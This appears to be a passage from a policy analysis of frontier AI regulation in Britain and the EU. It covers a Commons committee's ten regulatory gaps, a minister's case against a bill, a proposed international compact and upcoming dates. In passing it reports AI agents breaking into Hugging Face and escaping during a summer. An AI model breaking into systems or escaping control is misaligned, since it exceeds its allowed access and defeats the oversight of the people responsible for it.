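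Parliamentarians had been asking about this for over a year. In October 2025 one asked what difference compulsory testing before release would make to public safety. Narayan replied that AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament. In April 2026 he argued, in another answer on the site, that in the "vast majority" of cases Britain should regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. That wording allows exceptions, and frontier models are the obvious candidates.

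After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, letter of 4 September 2026).

### Narayan's case against a bill

Narayan explained at Labour's 2026 conference why he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports that he said Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and, he thought, copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

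Lawyers told Breese that he had gone too far. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said he was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but has probably not committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing cited the closest thing to a test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

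The Getty case points to a larger problem with Narayan's argument. British companies and public bodies mostly use models that foreign companies trained abroad, and a rule about copying in Britain does not make those models safer. Labour ministers had also been trying to remove both obstacles he relied on, by planning more data centres and consulting on looser copyright rules.

His argument is stronger if the proposal is only to ban building superintelligence in Britain. Such a ban would bind few companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But most of the MPs' proposals are about testing, reporting and the power to stop a release, and his argument doesn't address those.

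### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven of whose eleven members are Labour, has made the fullest case for legislation. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October. The MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and government officials.

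*Guardrails for growth* came out five weeks later, on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that the recent incidents had damaged that trust. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but these don't measure how much of that gain depends on regulation. Kyle had made the same link between rules and growth in 2024, when he was still promising a law.

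The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The EU already has something close to half of what the MPs thought was missing:

| Gap in Britain | Nearest duty or power in the AI Act or the Code | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | The Act defines systemic risk, but each company sets its own risk tiers | Partial |
| Statutory access to models | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself | Close |
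| Independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators normally test the model, but the company chooses them; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Partial |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Signatories manage risk during development too, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers unreleased models | Partial |
| Safety evidence before release | The company assesses the risk and normally sends a model report by the release date; it needs no approval | Close |
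| Mandatory incident reporting | The Act requires reports, and the Code sets deadlines | Close |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Close |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Models with systemic risk get no open-source exemption, and safeguards must suit the method of release; no separate test before publishing weights | Partial |
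| Liability and redress | No right to compensation | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it | Close |

The gap on liability exists partly because the Commission dropped its planned AI Liability Directive. A revised EU law on defective products, which covers software, is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, but it is separate from the AI Act. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that powerful developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Conservative ministers had made a similar argument in 2024 about the biased recruitment tool.

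The committee would go further than the EU on acceptable risk. Its members wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Under the Code, the company makes that decision first, and the AI Office can challenge it. A public threshold would be a real change, but also the hardest of the ten gaps to fill. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

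Open-weight models are hard for both Britain and the EU to regulate, because neither a minister nor the Commission can recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control. Any safeguard would have to be in place before a model is published, and the developer may have no office in Britain.

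### Five approaches and a possible regulator

The committee thought that Britain might need five kinds of action together, since each has limits on its own:

- Targeted laws and rules would deal with known risks. Ministers already work this way, as with the ban on nudification tools.
- A statutory duty would require developers to prevent harm. British employers have a comparable duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable.
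- A digital rights framework would give people protections and remedies.
- Criminal law would punish people who misuse models to cause harm.
- International cooperation would lead to a convention on AI safety.

This combination draws on both older accounts of AI risk. Its rights framework is close to the EU's thinking, and its emphasis on crime is typical of recent British policy. Unlike the rules about particular harms that Narayan prefers, the duty to prevent harm could cover dangers nobody has identified yet. But a developer would want to know in advance how much prevention is enough. The EU faced the same problem with Article 55 and needed a long code to fill in the details.

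The new powers would need a regulator to use them. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to take on the job, with authority to oversee frontier models and enforce safety standards. AISI has the expertise, but companies might tell it less if it could punish them. In British aviation, the Civil Aviation Authority enforces safety rules, while a separate branch investigates accidents without assigning blame. A separate AI regulator could similarly leave AISI to test and advise, although the two bodies would compete for the same scarce staff.

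The government's formal reply to the committee is due by about 18 January 2027, under the usual two-month deadline. Burnham gave an early indication of the government's position on 30 November. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told him that his four guardrails echoed many of its principles. The two overlap on incident reporting and independent verification, but the guardrails do not include a legal right of access to models, a power to halt a release, liability or protection for whistleblowers. Two days later, Business Quarter reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation. The committee's report, by contrast, focused mainly on domestic action in the short and medium term.

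### A British law close to the Code

Britain could copy the main duties that the EU places on frontier developers, which cover risk assessment, outside testing, incident reports and security. ControlAI's proposal and much of the committee's report point in this direction. In a June debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer urged the government to do for AI safety what it was already doing for cybersecurity, and said that Britain "fears impeding growth and points to Europe" as a warning. That fear and the time a bill would take are probably the main obstacles.

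Ministers' ties to AI companies may be another influence on British legislation. In her letter, Onwurah also complained that Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Anthropic's chief executive has called for more government action, so Clifford would not necessarily lobby against a law, but his appointment could affect what kind of law ministers hear about.

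A British law close to the Code would be fairly cheap for companies that already serve both markets. Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model from the earlier example, sells it in London as well as Paris. It trains Kestrel once, protects one set of weights and tests for cyber offence once. It could then send the report it prepared for the AI Office to a British regulator for little more than legal fees. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider pattern the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more.

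British customers already benefit from this without any British law. But the company sends its full model report to the AI Office, and British ministers have no right to see it. The Commission could have Kestrel withdrawn from the EU market while it stayed on sale in Britain. A company could also release a model in Britain first or offer it there with fewer restrictions, since it can vary filters and customer checks by country much more easily than training.

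Opponents of alignment with the EU argue that Britain could lose its early access to models. Companies may show more to a friendly tester than to a regulator, as Clifford seems to have feared. The September dispute complicates both sides' arguments. Goodwill did not prevent AISI from losing access for 17 days, but a British law might not have helped either. An American company given conflicting instructions by the British and American governments would probably have obeyed its own. Britain's strongest threat would have been to keep the model off the British market, which is much smaller than the EU's.

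The other objection is that a statute can take years to change. Britain and the EU had also just promised in November to respect each other's "regulatory autonomy". But copying the Code's duties would not require Britain to follow every later EU change. Parliament could put general duties in an act and leave the technical details to a British code that ministers update, which would also meet the committee's demand for more flexible regulation.

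Of the likely British changes, this one would do most to reduce the difference in remedies, but it would do less about rights. A law limited to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation would match the Code's compulsory list but still fall some way short of the AI Act, which also covers hiring and credit scoring. The stronger protection of equality and privacy that the human rights committee demands would bring the British and EU accounts of risk closer on rights.

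### Security powers and voluntary testing

The British government may get some power over AI developers without passing an AI bill. In mid-October ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

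Earlier that month, Narayan had said that a cyberattack on Britain like a recent one on Australian healthcare was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The government was considering how the bill could help to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan also said that Britain would not "look to law alone", but would rely on its scientific expertise and institutions.

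The clause would address one of the most important gaps the committee identified if Parliament passes it in the form Smith describes. AISI could continue testing most models by agreement, but companies would know that ministers could require it. The arrangement suits a government that wants to act on security without appearing to regulate the whole industry, and it needs no separate bill.

Using the power abroad would be harder than getting it into law. The committee noted that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. An American administration that objects to foreign controls on its technology companies might also see the clause as hostile. A power in a cybersecurity law would also fit hacking and escaped AI agents better than biological weapons or manipulation, unless the clause defines security broadly.

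The Prime Minister's Office says the rest of the bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks to the authorities within 24 hours. On this description, if a gang used Kestrel to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, while the Code puts a duty on Kestrel's developer. The hospital may not know which model the gang used, so Britain would need the new clause, or another law, to get that information from the developer.

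Security powers would narrow the difference between British and EU remedies, because both Britain and the EU could inspect models. But they would also focus Britain's account of AI risk more on national security, and they would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased model.

One version of this path relies even less on compulsion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on seeing models before release and help build a market of independent British testers. AISI would set requirements for the most sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body would certify firms that met them. That could provide more independent testers, but a developer could still refuse them access.

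### A common floor through the Manchester Compact

Burnham prefers an international agreement. He proposed one in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relying on Politico). By the end of November it was called the "Manchester Compact" and had four guardrails as a starting point. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments without their own institutes check whether companies were keeping their promises.

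The committee also supports an international agreement, and opened a call for evidence on a global convention alongside its report. A convention is normally a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. Burnham had not said whether his compact would bind anyone, and a voluntary one would add little to the promises companies have made since 2023.

The EU is a member of the G20 in its own right, so British and EU negotiators would work on the same text. The EU should find most of the guardrails easy to accept because its own rules already go further. A binding minimum would therefore mainly require changes in Britain and the United States. But if the minimum were very low, companies might use it to argue that the EU's extra requirements are excessive, and the compact could weaken the Code.

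According to the Greek news site Enikos, Politico's account of the plan lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Politico's headline describes a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that a smaller group might proceed if the whole G20 cannot agree. That group might well include the EU, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Britain usually signed the five recent summit texts when the Americans did, so its decision on an agreement without Washington would show whether Burnham had changed that pattern.

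Timing is another problem. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects the Manchester summit in November 2027 but suspects, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his schedule could shift dramatically. AISI's directors had just told him that capabilities might outpace control. If they are right, a year is a long time to wait for a text that may still need national laws to enforce it.

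The compact would bring the British and EU accounts of AI risk closer if it named the same severe dangers and led both sides to impose similar requirements on developers. If it contained only the principles, it would mostly repeat what the two leaders had already agreed about the problems in 2026.

### A weaker EU regime

The difference could also shrink if the EU asks less of companies. Large American developers have lobbied against parts of the AI Act, the United States government has objected to European technology rules, and many European leaders want less regulation so that their industry can compete. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators postponed important duties shortly before they were due to begin, but kept the start date for enforcement against frontier models.

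The frontier rules could weaken even if legislators never amend them. The AI Office, with its small evaluation unit, could fall behind, accept incomplete answers or avoid a legal fight with a large developer. A court could also rule that the Act does not cover models still in testing. The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic should provide early evidence of how firmly the Commission will act.

Political support for the frontier rules is stronger than it was in early 2025. Von der Leyen has praised the AI Act as a guardrail, several national leaders have called for compulsory testing, and members of the European Parliament are asking for more enforcement. After a summer in which AI agents escaped, an attempt to exempt frontier developers seems likely to meet more resistance than a further delay to the rules on hiring and credit scoring.

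The effect would depend on which rules the EU relaxed. If it kept the frontier duties and postponed the others again, the part of EU law in force would be closer to British priorities, though the EU would still have legal powers that Britain lacks. If it stopped enforcing the frontier duties, both sides would rely largely on companies' cooperation. Either change would be convergence under Knill's definition, even if people on both sides had less protection than before.

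### Dates to watch

Several events in the next year should help to distinguish these paths:

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Britain's National Cyber Action Plan | Any duties for AI developers, as opposed to advice for their customers |
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | AISI's proposed standards and the American response to them |
| From December 2026 | Possible EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether the Commission orders changes or imposes fines |
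| About 18 January 2027 | British government's reply to the committee | A commitment to compulsory access, reporting or powers to halt a release |
| 2 August 2027 | EU enforcement extends to older general-purpose models | Whether the AI Office has the staff to use its wider powers |
| November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | Binding duties, and whether the United States and China accept them |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for sensitive uses of AI begin | Another postponement |

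The cyber bill has no fixed completion date, but the enacted wording of its AI clause will be one of the clearest signs of British policy. A frontier AI bill in the next King's Speech would mean that ministers had stopped waiting for Manchester. If they do wait, they could hardly introduce a bill before 2028, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029.
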